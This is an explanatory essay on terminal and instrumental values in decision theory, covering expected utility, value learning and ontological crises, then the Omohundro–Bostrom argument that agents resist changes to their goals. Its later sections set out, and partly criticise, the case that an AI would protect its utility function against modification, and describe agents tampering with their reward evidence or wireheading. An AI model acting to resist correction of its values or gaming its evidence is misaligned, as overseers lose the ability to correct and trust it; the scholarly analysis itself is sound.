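# Terminal and instrumental values, and why a consistent agent should keep its terminal values

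## What terminal and instrumental values are

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants for the results it expects. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes and wants, usually a person, though a computer program can be one too. Terminal values are also called final goals, final ends or terminal goals. Philosophers have argued about them since ancient Greece, mostly as "ends" as opposed to "means".

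The distinction also matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Agents often gain and drop instrumental values as they learn more about what leads to what. But according to a standard argument, a rational agent should never want to change its terminal values, because it can judge the change only by the values it has now. Whether "never" is right depends a good deal on what exactly a terminal value is, and the obvious definition is a bad one.

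Ordinary planning already involves the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, begins with someone who wants chocolate from a supermarket a mile away. To drive there, they have to get into the car, which means opening the door, which requires the keys, so they put the keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

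Once the shop has no chocolate, every want in that chain disappears except the last, the want for chocolate. The person wanted the keys, the car and the drive only as ways of getting chocolate from that shop. They still want chocolate, so they look for another way to get it.

People rarely confuse terminal and instrumental values when making plans, but they do when talking about them. Yudkowsky partly blames English, which uses the verb "want" for both. A man can say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin," but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her.

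A person can value something terminally and still give it up if its consequences would be bad enough. Suppose the sister's recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep, but he would not give her the penicillin. Defining a terminal value as something wanted whatever follows from it would wrongly imply that her survival was never a terminal value of his, and that he wanted to save her only because he believed no black hole would result. Hardly anyone would have a terminal value under that definition, since one can imagine a bad enough consequence of almost anything.

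### A decision in four parts

Yudkowsky's way out is a small mathematical model of choice with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function and a conditional probability function. The utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. For the sister with pneumonia, the numbers in the essay are these:

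| Action | Chance that she lives (utility 1) | Chance that she dies (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Withhold penicillin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last column follows from the other two. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

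For penicillin that is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and for withholding it 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent takes the action with the highest figure, so the brother gives the penicillin.

Nobody could run their life this way, because a plan with many steps has to count as a single "action", and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. The model has to score every plan, including all those a human planner would throw out because they start with shooting oneself in the foot. The model is still precise enough to deal with the black hole.

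In the model, an outcome is the complete way things turn out, so it does not lead to further outcomes. "She recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is one outcome with one utility. Suppose the sister's survival adds 1 to the utility of any outcome that includes it, and the loss of the Earth subtracts 1,001. Recovery with the Earth intact then has a utility of 1, death with the Earth intact has 0, and recovery followed by the black hole has −1,000. If her recovery is certain to bring on the black hole, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 0 = −900. Withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−1,000) + 0.7 × 0 = −300, which is still very bad but better than giving it.

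So the brother withholds the penicillin, even though his sister's survival still adds 1 to the utility of any outcome in which it occurs. A terminal value is better defined as something that counts directly in the utility of a whole outcome. It remains terminal even when other terms in the same utility function outweigh it.

### Why "everyone is really selfish" looks true

Outcomes have utilities, while actions have expected utilities, which the agent calculates from the utilities and probabilities of the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this distinction in almost the same terms as the one between ends and means, with outcomes as the objects of an agent's non-instrumental preferences and acts as the objects of its instrumental ones.

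Yudkowsky uses the distinction between terminal and instrumental values to argue against the familiar cynical claim that people care only about their own states of mind. In his example, a philosopher says that a mother who seems to care about her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, which does nothing for the mother's happiness. The philosopher answers that she still did it because she valued that choice above the others.

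The answer sounds like the original claim but is a different one. The original claim was about utilities, and it was that the only outcomes that matter to the mother are states of her own mind. A mother like that would be indifferent between any two futures in which her own experience was the same, so she would value a convincing illusion that her son was safe as much as his actual safety. She would also be very unlikely to die for him. The fallback claim is that, of the actions open to her, she took the one with the highest expected utility by her own values. Every agent that maximises expected utility does that, whatever it values, so the fallback claim gives no information about what the mother wants. Yudkowsky compares the slide from one claim to the other to a programming error in which someone passes a value of one type where another type is required.

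The mother acts because she imagines her son alive, and a subtler version of the cynic's case starts from the fact that this happens in her head. But she is imagining a living son, and a living son is not a state of her mind. If her goal were her own belief, she would aim for a future in which she believes he is alive, and would not care whether he really was.

Some people may have utility functions that depend only on their own feelings. Expected utility theory permits that, just as it permits someone to prefer sacrificing his own life to letting his child die. The theory doesn't determine which of these describes a given person, so a cynic who claims that someone cares only about his own feelings needs evidence that could have shown otherwise.

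### Where instrumental values come from

Oddly, the four-part model contains no instrumental values. It links actions directly to outcomes. If someone throws a rock that knocks an apple off a branch, the throw is the action and the apple on the ground is the outcome, but the model does not include the rock's flight.

Instrumental values reappear once the agent represents how events cause other events. Suppose that some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about. An agent that wants C can then plan in two stages, first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B. B now has instrumental value, while C may be a terminal value or another step towards something else. On Yudkowsky's account, planning this way only saves effort. The agent could in principle ignore B and compute the expected utility of each action directly, and it ought to do so wherever the usual link from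 B to C fails. For example, getting into the car is normally a good step towards driving to the shop, but not if the agent gets in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

Yudkowsky therefore places instrumental values in the conditional probability function. For a fixed utility function, they depend entirely on the agent's beliefs about what causes what. Suppose the brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it cures pneumonia. In the simplest case, the two rows of the table swap, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9. He now wants to keep penicillin from her, but the utilities are still 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.

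This separation of desire from belief is older than Yudkowsky's essay. The statistician Leonard Savage built it into his theory of choice in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent's desires in Savage's theory are about outcomes, while its beliefs are about "states", the features of the world that the agent cannot control and may be unsure about.

Instrumental values come from terminal values, so an agent doesn't need a separate terminal value for everything it does. An agent whose only terminal value was to leave as many descendants as possible would still eat, because starving would leave it with few descendants. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to step out of the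 way of a truck, because it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed. If being crushed were the best way to get the coffee delivered, such a robot might accept it more readily than a human would.

The distinction also helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about terminal values. Two people who argue about whether a gun ban would lower or raise crime disagree about a fact, and better evidence could in principle settle the matter. Yudkowsky doubts that the two sides in disputes about female circumcision share a goal and differ only over how to reach it. The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Reducing crime feels like a basic value, but on reflection most people want it for the sake of human lives and happiness. People easily make mistakes when they sort their terminal values from the rest, and in *Terminal Value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki,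 JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek doubt that human values divide so cleanly.

### What the numbers mean

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's preferences. A utility of 1 for a sister's life therefore doesn't, on its own, show how much the agent values her life.

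If we multiply the penicillin utilities by 10 and add 2, her survival scores 12 and her death scores 2. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11, and withholding it has 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5, so the brother still gives it.

The numbers come from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We can place Bangkok on a scale between the other two by adjusting the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until this person finds it as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, and both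 scales represent the same preferences.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not arbitrary, and a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to choose by. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. This walker minds getting wet less, relative to carrying the umbrella, and should leave it at home.

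Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The agent can compare any two gambles. It never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A small enough risk of a very bad outcome never rules out a gamble. Finally, when two gambles share a part, that part does not affect which one the agent prefers. People often violate this last condition without seeming irrational, so "an agent that maximises expected utility" is a disputed idealisation.

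Utility represents an agent's preferences and is not a substance the agent tries to collect. Somebody who assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream and 5 to vanilla (the figures in Arbital's *Utility function*) wants the chocolate and has no further wish for eight units of anything. Scores also can't be compared across two utility functions. Two travellers may share every preference about the three cities, including gambles, even though one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it less bad than the other two. Their utility numbers would not show this difference. For the same reason, an agent would gain nothing by swapping its utility function for one with larger numbers.

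### Ends, means and intrinsic worth

The idea that people must want some things for their own sake goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. People make bridles for riding, and cavalrymen ride for victory. Aristotle argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on for ever and desire would be "empty and vain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) presents the argument as a conversation about why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it pleases them. If the questioner keeps asking why each thing is good, eventually the only answer left is that it just is.

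The argument supports the claim that each chain of reasons has at least one stopping point, but it doesn't show that all chains stop at the same one. A utility function can have a term for each of the agent's terminal values. Aristotle allows that there may be more than one final end before he concludes that happiness is the most final.

He also saw that people can value one thing in both ways. They choose wealth and flutes only as means. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for themselves, since they would choose each even if nothing came of it, and partly for the sake of happiness. Happiness is the only thing they never choose as a means. Aristotle ranks what people never choose as a means above what they choose in both ways. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard finds this ranking puzzling if taken at face value, since it is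 unclear why being useless would make something better. Plato, by contrast, had put justice in the "fairest" class of goods because people love it both for itself and for its results. On Korsgaard's reading, Aristotle gives the top rank to whatever makes a human life worth choosing.

A utility function can represent valuing something both for itself and for its effects. Suppose a woman enjoys her evening walk, and this adds 2 to the utility of any outcome that includes it. Good health adds 10, and she believes that walking raises her chance of good health from 0.5 to 0.6. The walk is then worth 3 to her, 2 for itself and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for her health. If her doctor convinces her that walking makes no difference to her health, its value falls to 2 and she still goes out. If she had walked only for her health, its value would have fallen to 0.

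Many writers, including JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, use "intrinsic value" as another name for terminal value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that this confuses two separate questions. The first is whether people value a thing for its own sake, as a final good, or for the sake of something else, as an instrumental good. The second is whether the thing's value comes from itself, which makes it intrinsic, or from some other source, which makes it extrinsic. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who long for one would not trade it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they do not want it merely as a means of keeping warm. Yet it would be absurd to call the coat valuable in itself, because nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

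Other philosophers have questioned both halves of this distinction. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for its connection with his marriage, not exactly for its own sake and not for its effects. Yudkowsky's model has no third category, so this attachment has to go into the utility function, as a preference for outcomes in which he still has that ring, because it does not depend on what the ring will bring about. Langton also points out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody discovered it. This is true of what penicillin could do, but it was not yet an instrumental value in the decision theorist's sense, because no agent wanted it for anything.

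Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, objects to the mink coat example itself. If the coat is valuable even partly because it keeps out the cold, its value derives from the value of something else, and the leading accounts of final value exclude anything whose value is derivative in that way. Tucker would call the coat's value sentimental. The objection is serious for a theory of which things are worth having for their own sake, but it matters much less to a theory of choice, where "terminal" describes the role a want plays in an agent's decisions. Langton's miser is foolish to love money for its own sake, but money is still one of his terminal values.

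## What counts as changing a terminal value

Suppose the brother in the penicillin example stopped caring whether his sister lived. His beliefs about penicillin would not change, but he would no longer assign a higher utility to an outcome in which she recovers than to one in which she dies. This would be a real change of terminal value, because he would rank complete outcomes differently and no fact he had learned would account for it.

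Other changes can look like a change in terminal values from outside. An agent may start pursuing something different because it has learned a fact, because its goal was conditional, because it has found out more about what it values, or because it now describes the world with different concepts. The standard argument is only for keeping terminal values, so it matters which of these count as changing them.

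### New facts and conditional goals

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Getting in has a utility of 20 for her, applying and being turned down has −10, and not applying has 0. If her chance of getting in is 0.4, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies.

Now suppose she hears that her chance is only 0.3. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she drops the plan, though her utilities haven't changed. Suppose instead that her chance stays at 0.4 but she comes to mind wasted effort more, so that a rejection has a utility of −15. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−15) = −1, and again she drops the plan. Someone who saw only that she never applied couldn't tell which had happened. Strohmaier and Messerli call the change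 derived if it comes from new information and fundamental if it doesn't.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies the argument for keeping one's values only to final, or terminal, goals. The argument does not cover changes to the instrumental values derived from those goals.

An agent with a conditional goal can change what it pursues without changing the goal. A woman might want her house to go to her brother if he outlives her and to his daughter if he doesn't. When he dies she rewrites her will, but what she wanted already covered that case. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an artificial agent that wants X if a certain mathematical conjecture is false and Y if it is true. Suppose X has a utility of 1 if the conjecture is false, Y has a utility of 1 if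 it is true, and everything else has 0. While the agent thinks the conjecture has a 0.3 chance of being true, X has an expected utility of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, so it works on X. Once it proves the conjecture, X has an expected utility of 0 and Y has 1, so it abandons X completely without altering its utility function. It would have no reason to alter the function, except perhaps to free the memory used to store the half it no longer needs.

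The goal must have been conditional before the agent saw the proof, though. An agent that simply wanted X, and began wanting Y when it saw the proof, would have changed its terminal values. We could tell the two agents apart by offering them, before the proof, an easy way to arrange for Y in case the conjecture turned out to be true. The agent with the conditional goal would accept, while the one that simply wanted X would want X arranged whether or not the conjecture was true.

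### Not knowing what one values

It is less obvious how an agent could learn what its terminal values are. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains that learning means correcting something against a standard. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen because it won more often when it kept her, but it will still sacrifice her to win the game. If an agent corrected a supposedly terminal goal in the same way, the standard it used would be its real terminal goal, and the goal it corrected would only have been a means.

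Bostrom's answer, which Petersen discusses, is to imagine a machine whose final goal is to realise the values that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine can't open the envelope, but it can learn about the writer and revise its guesses about what is inside. Its goal stays the same, and only its beliefs about the note change. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs.

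In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey gave this idea a mathematical form. His "value learner" has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that assigns each one a probability, given the agent's history so far, meaning everything it has done and observed. It scores each possible complete history h like this:

score(h) = sum over all candidates U of P(U, given h) × U(h)

It then takes the action with the highest expected score. The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your workplace or your home. To put numbers on it, suppose one candidate function gives 1 for a sandwich at work and 0 for one at home, and the other does the reverse. The drone's rule gives the "work" function a probability of 0.6 unless you send a message, in which case it relies entirely on the message.

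| History | Score |
|---|---|
| No message, sandwich delivered to work | 0.6 |
| No message, sandwich delivered to home | 0.4 |
| Message from home, sandwich delivered to work | 0 |
| Message from home, sandwich delivered to home | 1 |

When the drone sets off for your workplace, gets a message that you are at home, and turns round, its terminal values stay the same. Every number in the table was fixed before it took off, and the message only ruled out some of the rows. Hibbard makes the general point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the weighted sum in Dewey's proposal is itself a utility function that never changes. Reprogramming the drone to ignore messages would change its terminal values, because it would change the table.

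A fixed function of this kind can still lead to results nobody wanted. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent able to influence its own evidence may knowingly do worse by every one of its candidate functions. Suppose the agent is scored by whichever function the evidence points to. If it leaves the evidence alone, the outcome is worth 10 by function A and 3 by function B, and the evidence points to B, so it scores 3. If it tampers with the evidence, the outcome is worth only 9 by A and 2 by B, but the evidence points to A, so it scores 9. It therefore tampers. The agent is maximising one overall utility function throughout, although it looks as if it is switching to an easier goal.

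People also discover what they value, usually without consulting a list of candidates. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees it as something to fight over or divide. When they think harder about what they want, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want most. London and Mohseni treat this as each person making an existing commitment more precise, which they distinguish from transforming preferences.

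Their model has a condition that helps separate the two. The value an agent now puts on an option must equal the average value it expects to put on it after further thought. Suppose the baker values half the orange at 5. He might think reflection is equally likely to raise this to 8 or lower it to 2, since the average is still 5. But he can't expect the average to be 7 and still value it at 5. A man fails this condition if he knows that a month in a casino will make him fonder of gambling but doesn't value gambling more now as a result. On London and Mohseni's model, the change he expects isn't a refinement of his values.

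### When the old concepts no longer fit

Sometimes an agent discovers that the world doesn't contain the things its goal was about. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects in its new model and may not appear there at all, so its utility function no longer applies to anything it can describe. The agent has to restate its goal before it can plan.

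The problem arises even in a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five squares. The natural way to restate its goal is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, although de Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the goal might instead be to stand one step short of the end.

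De Blanc's method matches the new corridor's squares to the old one's so that the two models agree as closely as possible about how the agent moves and what it sees. Each new square then gets the average utility of the old squares it matches, weighted by the strength of the match. When de Blanc ran this on a computer, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, so the right-hand end got a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

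The middle square of the five matched the second and third squares of the old corridor about equally. If the agent had originally wanted to stand on the second square, its restated goal would have given the new middle square a utility of about 0.5, though its original goal gave every square a utility of either 0 or 1.

Sources differ on whether a restated goal is still the same goal. Bostrom mentions de Blanc's problem in a footnote and describes the agent as changing only its representation of the goal. When Strohmaier and Messerli use Savage's version of decision theory, they count a change as fundamental if the agent reorders the outcomes or if the set of states, acts or outcomes itself changes. By that standard, an agent that goes from four squares to five has changed its fundamental preferences even if it still heads for the right-hand end.

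The disagreement is about what defines a goal. If a goal is defined by what it refers to in the world, then "the right-hand end" is still the same goal after the agent discovers a fifth square. If it is defined by the utility function together with the outcomes it covers, then the discovery replaces the old goal with a similar one. This hardly matters when two models differ only in their labels, and de Blanc requires a translation to be pure relabelling in that case. It matters more for the middle square, whose utility of 0.5 came from the matching method, which de Blanc calls ad hoc. A different method could have given a different number. The agent can't use its old utility function to decide which translation is faithful, because that function isn't defined for a corridor with five squares. Telling an agent to keep its terminal values therefore doesn't help it much when it has to choose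 between translations.

An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its own sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same even if its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

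The drone's change of direction is compatible with one fixed utility function, but so is every other change of direction. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to construct such a function for any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The function gives 1 at each step if the agent does what the policy picks and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy therefore gets the highest possible utility, however senseless its behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground and so maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever it in fact does.

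A man collects stamps until he is fifty, then loses interest in them and collects coins. Most people would say that his values changed. But we can describe him with a utility function that assigns 1 to a life of stamps until fifty and coins afterwards, and 0 to every other life. By that function, his terminal values stayed the same throughout. We could construct a similar function for any other life he might have led, so by this standard nobody can fail to keep their terminal values, and advice to keep them is useless. The cynic's claim that the mother must have valued her choice above the others, since she made it, has the same problem.

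Yet some serious theories describe an apparent change of values as something else. Dietrich and List (2011) note that standard models of rational choice don't allow genuine preference change, since an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes stay fixed and only its information changes. The economist Gary Becker went further and proposed explaining behaviour in general by tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. Bradley examines this thesis in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*.

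Some of these descriptions can be tested. Petersen discusses Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous after ghosts visit him. We might say that he stopped valuing wealth and started valuing good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and was wrong about how to achieve it. These accounts predict different behavior if Scrooge finds that generosity makes him miserable. He should go back to his money if he only ever wanted happiness, but he may carry on giving if he now values other people's good cheer for its own sake. A utility function that gives 1 for hoarding until the ghosts come and for giving afterwards also fits the story, but only because it was written to match what Scrooge was already known to do.

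Miller and colleagues reinterpret "wireheading" in a similar way. An agent seems to want X and has an internal gauge that measures its progress towards X. It then discovers that it can set the gauge directly, and loses interest in X. Miller and colleagues think we were wrong about its goal, which was a high reading all along. That is a good explanation if the reading already guided the agent's choices before it learned to tamper. If the tampering is the only evidence for this explanation, we could just as easily say that the agent's goal changed.

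### Giving the claim some content

One way to avoid this problem is to consider only agents that contain a utility function and use it to choose. In Everitt and colleagues' model of utility function changes, the agent acts on the world at every step and also selects the utility function it will use at the next step. It keeps its values by selecting the function it already has. Whether its values have changed then depends on the function stored inside it, not on one that an observer makes up afterwards to fit its behaviour. If the collector were such a machine, we could look inside it at forty-nine and see whether its function already included coins.

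An agent doesn't have to store its utility function. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the function is external to the agent and defines the problem its designer wants to solve, and the agent's program may or may not contain an explicit copy. A program without a copy has no stored function to protect, and the designer's function stays the same however the program changes itself. This may be one reason to agree with JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, who write that the concept of a terminal value doesn't usefully apply to all AIs.

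People don't seem to contain a table of utilities either, but something in them may play a similar role. Many economists have used "preferences" as shorthand for what people choose. On that view, there is nothing more to the collector's preferences than the record of purchases, and any function that fits the record is as good as any other. Strohmaier and Messerli hold instead that preferences are mental states that cause choices, partly because a preference that merely redescribed a choice couldn't explain it. On their view, there is a fact about whether the mental state that used to make the collector buy stamps is still there.

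Another solution is to limit what the utility function may depend on. Suppose the collector's utility function may depend only on what he owns, not on his age, and that extra money never makes an outcome worse. At forty, he trades a coin and a dollar for a stamp. At sixty, having learned nothing new about either and with his other possessions unchanged, he trades the stamp and another dollar to get the coin back. He has what he started with, minus two dollars. No single utility function of this kind fits both trades, so his values must have changed.

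A limit this strict also excludes things people value. Langton's husband wants the ring he was married in, but a rule based only on the physical properties of his possessions would treat a perfect replica as just as good. So the limit has to allow attachments to the past but still exclude "stamps until fifty, then coins". Expected utility theory doesn't determine where to set it.

Everitt and colleagues set their own limit on utility functions, which they call modification-independence. Utility may depend on the agent's actions in the world and its observations, but not on the changes it makes to itself, so two histories that differ only in those changes must get the same utility. The agents in their proofs therefore can't keep their utility functions merely because they like having them, or because the functions penalise tampering. The limit doesn't solve the triviality problem by itself,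 since the function that gives 1 for following a policy refers only to actions and observations and so satisfies the limit. An agent in their model can change its values because it has a particular utility function stored inside it, which it can keep or replace.

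## The argument for keeping one's terminal values

Suppose an agent contains a utility function, u, and could replace it with a different one, v. The standard argument that it should keep u has five premises:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to u, the function it has now.
2. Keeping u and switching to v are both among its possible actions.
3. The agent foresees that it will act to maximise u if it keeps u, and to maximise v if it switches.
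4. Acting to maximise v would lead to worse results, according to u, than acting to maximise u.
5. According to u, the agent's values make a difference only through what the agent does.

Switching therefore has a lower expected utility than keeping u, so the agent keeps u. It doesn't need a terminal value of staying the same to do so. Like the person in the chocolate example who wanted the car keys, it wants to have u tomorrow because it expects something good to come of it.

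### Omohundro, Bostrom and Gandhi

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives his reason: "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", and not some other utility function.

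His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than failing to pursue it. If the arsonist had destroyed the agent instead, the agent would have burned no books.

Adding a goal can also make an agent less successful at the goals it already has. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible, and argues that it would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too. The robot currently values only chess. If it has time for 1,000 games a day and would use 300 of them for checkers after the change, it would play only 700 games of chess.

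Omohundro also tries to explain why an agent would come to satisfy premise 1. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to look for faults like this and remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources, until it behaves like an agent that maximises expected utility.

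This is a reason to have consistent preferences, but it doesn't determine which ones to have. The agent could stop driving in circles by reversing any one of its three preferences, and it doesn't yet have a utility function it could use to choose which one. The argument for keeping one's terminal values therefore applies only once the agent's preferences are consistent enough to define a utility function u.

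Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to act on this reason, though other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge of the kind people feel. Most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

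Bostrom also argues that keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental to an agent than surviving. This seems wrong for humans only because survival is usually one of our final goals. If a program with the goal of making paperclips has copied itself, deleting one copy does little harm to that goal as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running. Changing the goal in every copy would do much more harm, even though all the copies would survive.

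Yudkowsky's version is a thought experiment about Gandhi, described in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and that he would murder people if he took it. He doesn't want anyone to be murdered, so he refuses.

In this argument, Gandhi refuses the pill because of the deaths it would lead to. Suppose instead that he will spend the rest of his life alone on an island. The argument would then give him no reason to refuse, because he couldn't kill anyone. Most of us would still expect him to refuse, presumably because he would hate to be someone who wants to kill. But that is a preference about his own values, and premise 5 excludes such preferences, so the example is convincing partly for a reason that the argument leaves out.

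Arbital adds that an agent can want to keep its preferences and still fail to. An agent will want to keep them if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands how its own workings affect the world. To succeed, it also needs either the skill to change itself without accidentally altering its preferences or enough caution to leave itself unchanged. Gandhi's case is easier because he knows exactly what is in the pill.

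### The core inequality

Most of premise 4 follows from the other premises, though it looks like a guess about the world. Let EU_u(P) be the expected utility of following policy P, measured by u. Let P_u be the policy the agent will follow if it keeps u, and P_v the policy it will follow if it adopts v.

If the agent is good at maximising u, then P_u is the best policy available by that standard:

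EU_u(P_u) ≥ EU_u(P), for every available policy P

P_v is one of the available policies, because an agent that keeps u could still do everything that it would have done with v. So we can put P_v in place of P:

EU_u(P_u) ≥ EU_u(P_v)

That completes the proof for a single choice. The proof doesn't depend on what u and v are, so it applies equally to Gandhi and to a machine that counts paperclips.

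The sign is "greater than or equal to", so the agent might lose nothing by switching. It loses something only if, in some situation that could arise, P_v would lead to an action that is worse according to u. Suppose a paperclip maker considers a v that is the same as u except that it assigns a higher value to making staples if someone delivers titanium wire. If there is a 0.02 chance of such a delivery, and the agent would then make 50 fewer paperclips, switching reduces the expected number of paperclips by 0.02 × 50 = 1. If there is no chance of it, the agent loses nothing by switching and has no reason to refuse. It also loses nothing by replacing u with 2u + 3, because both functions represent the same preferences.

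Everitt and colleagues close part of this gap by assuming that the agent assigns nonzero probability to every possible observation. A new policy that would choose badly after even one of these observations then has strictly lower expected utility. Without such an assumption, premise 4 is an extra claim about how u and v differ, and we have to check it for each pair.

The notation also hides premise 5. Writing EU_u(P) implies that we can calculate expected utility from the policy alone, without knowing which values led the agent to follow it. This holds only if the world responds to what the agent does and not to what it values. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume this in their model, where what the agent observes next can depend on its actions in the world but not on the changes it makes to itself. They call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have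 some integrity.

The inequality assumes that a policy has the same results whoever follows it. This would be false for an agent whose values other people could see. Suppose a merchant can inspect his customers' utility functions and sells wire only to customers who value honesty for its own sake. Two agents could follow exactly the same policy and still leave with different amounts of wire, so neither could use the inequality to decide which values to have. Omohundro, Bostrom, and Miller and colleagues all discuss cases of this kind as exceptions.

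### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Miller and colleagues illustrate the argument with an AI that makes paperclips and considers adopting thumbtacks as its goal. It needs some criterion to compare the two goals. Since it hasn't switched yet, the criterion is how many paperclips each goal would lead to. Suppose the results would be these:

| Choice | Paperclips (score by u) | Thumbtacks (score by v) |
|---|---|---|
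| Keep the paperclip goal | 100 | 0 |
| Switch to the thumbtack goal | 5 | 1,000 |

The AI looks at the paperclip column, sees that switching would cost it 95 paperclips, and keeps its goal.

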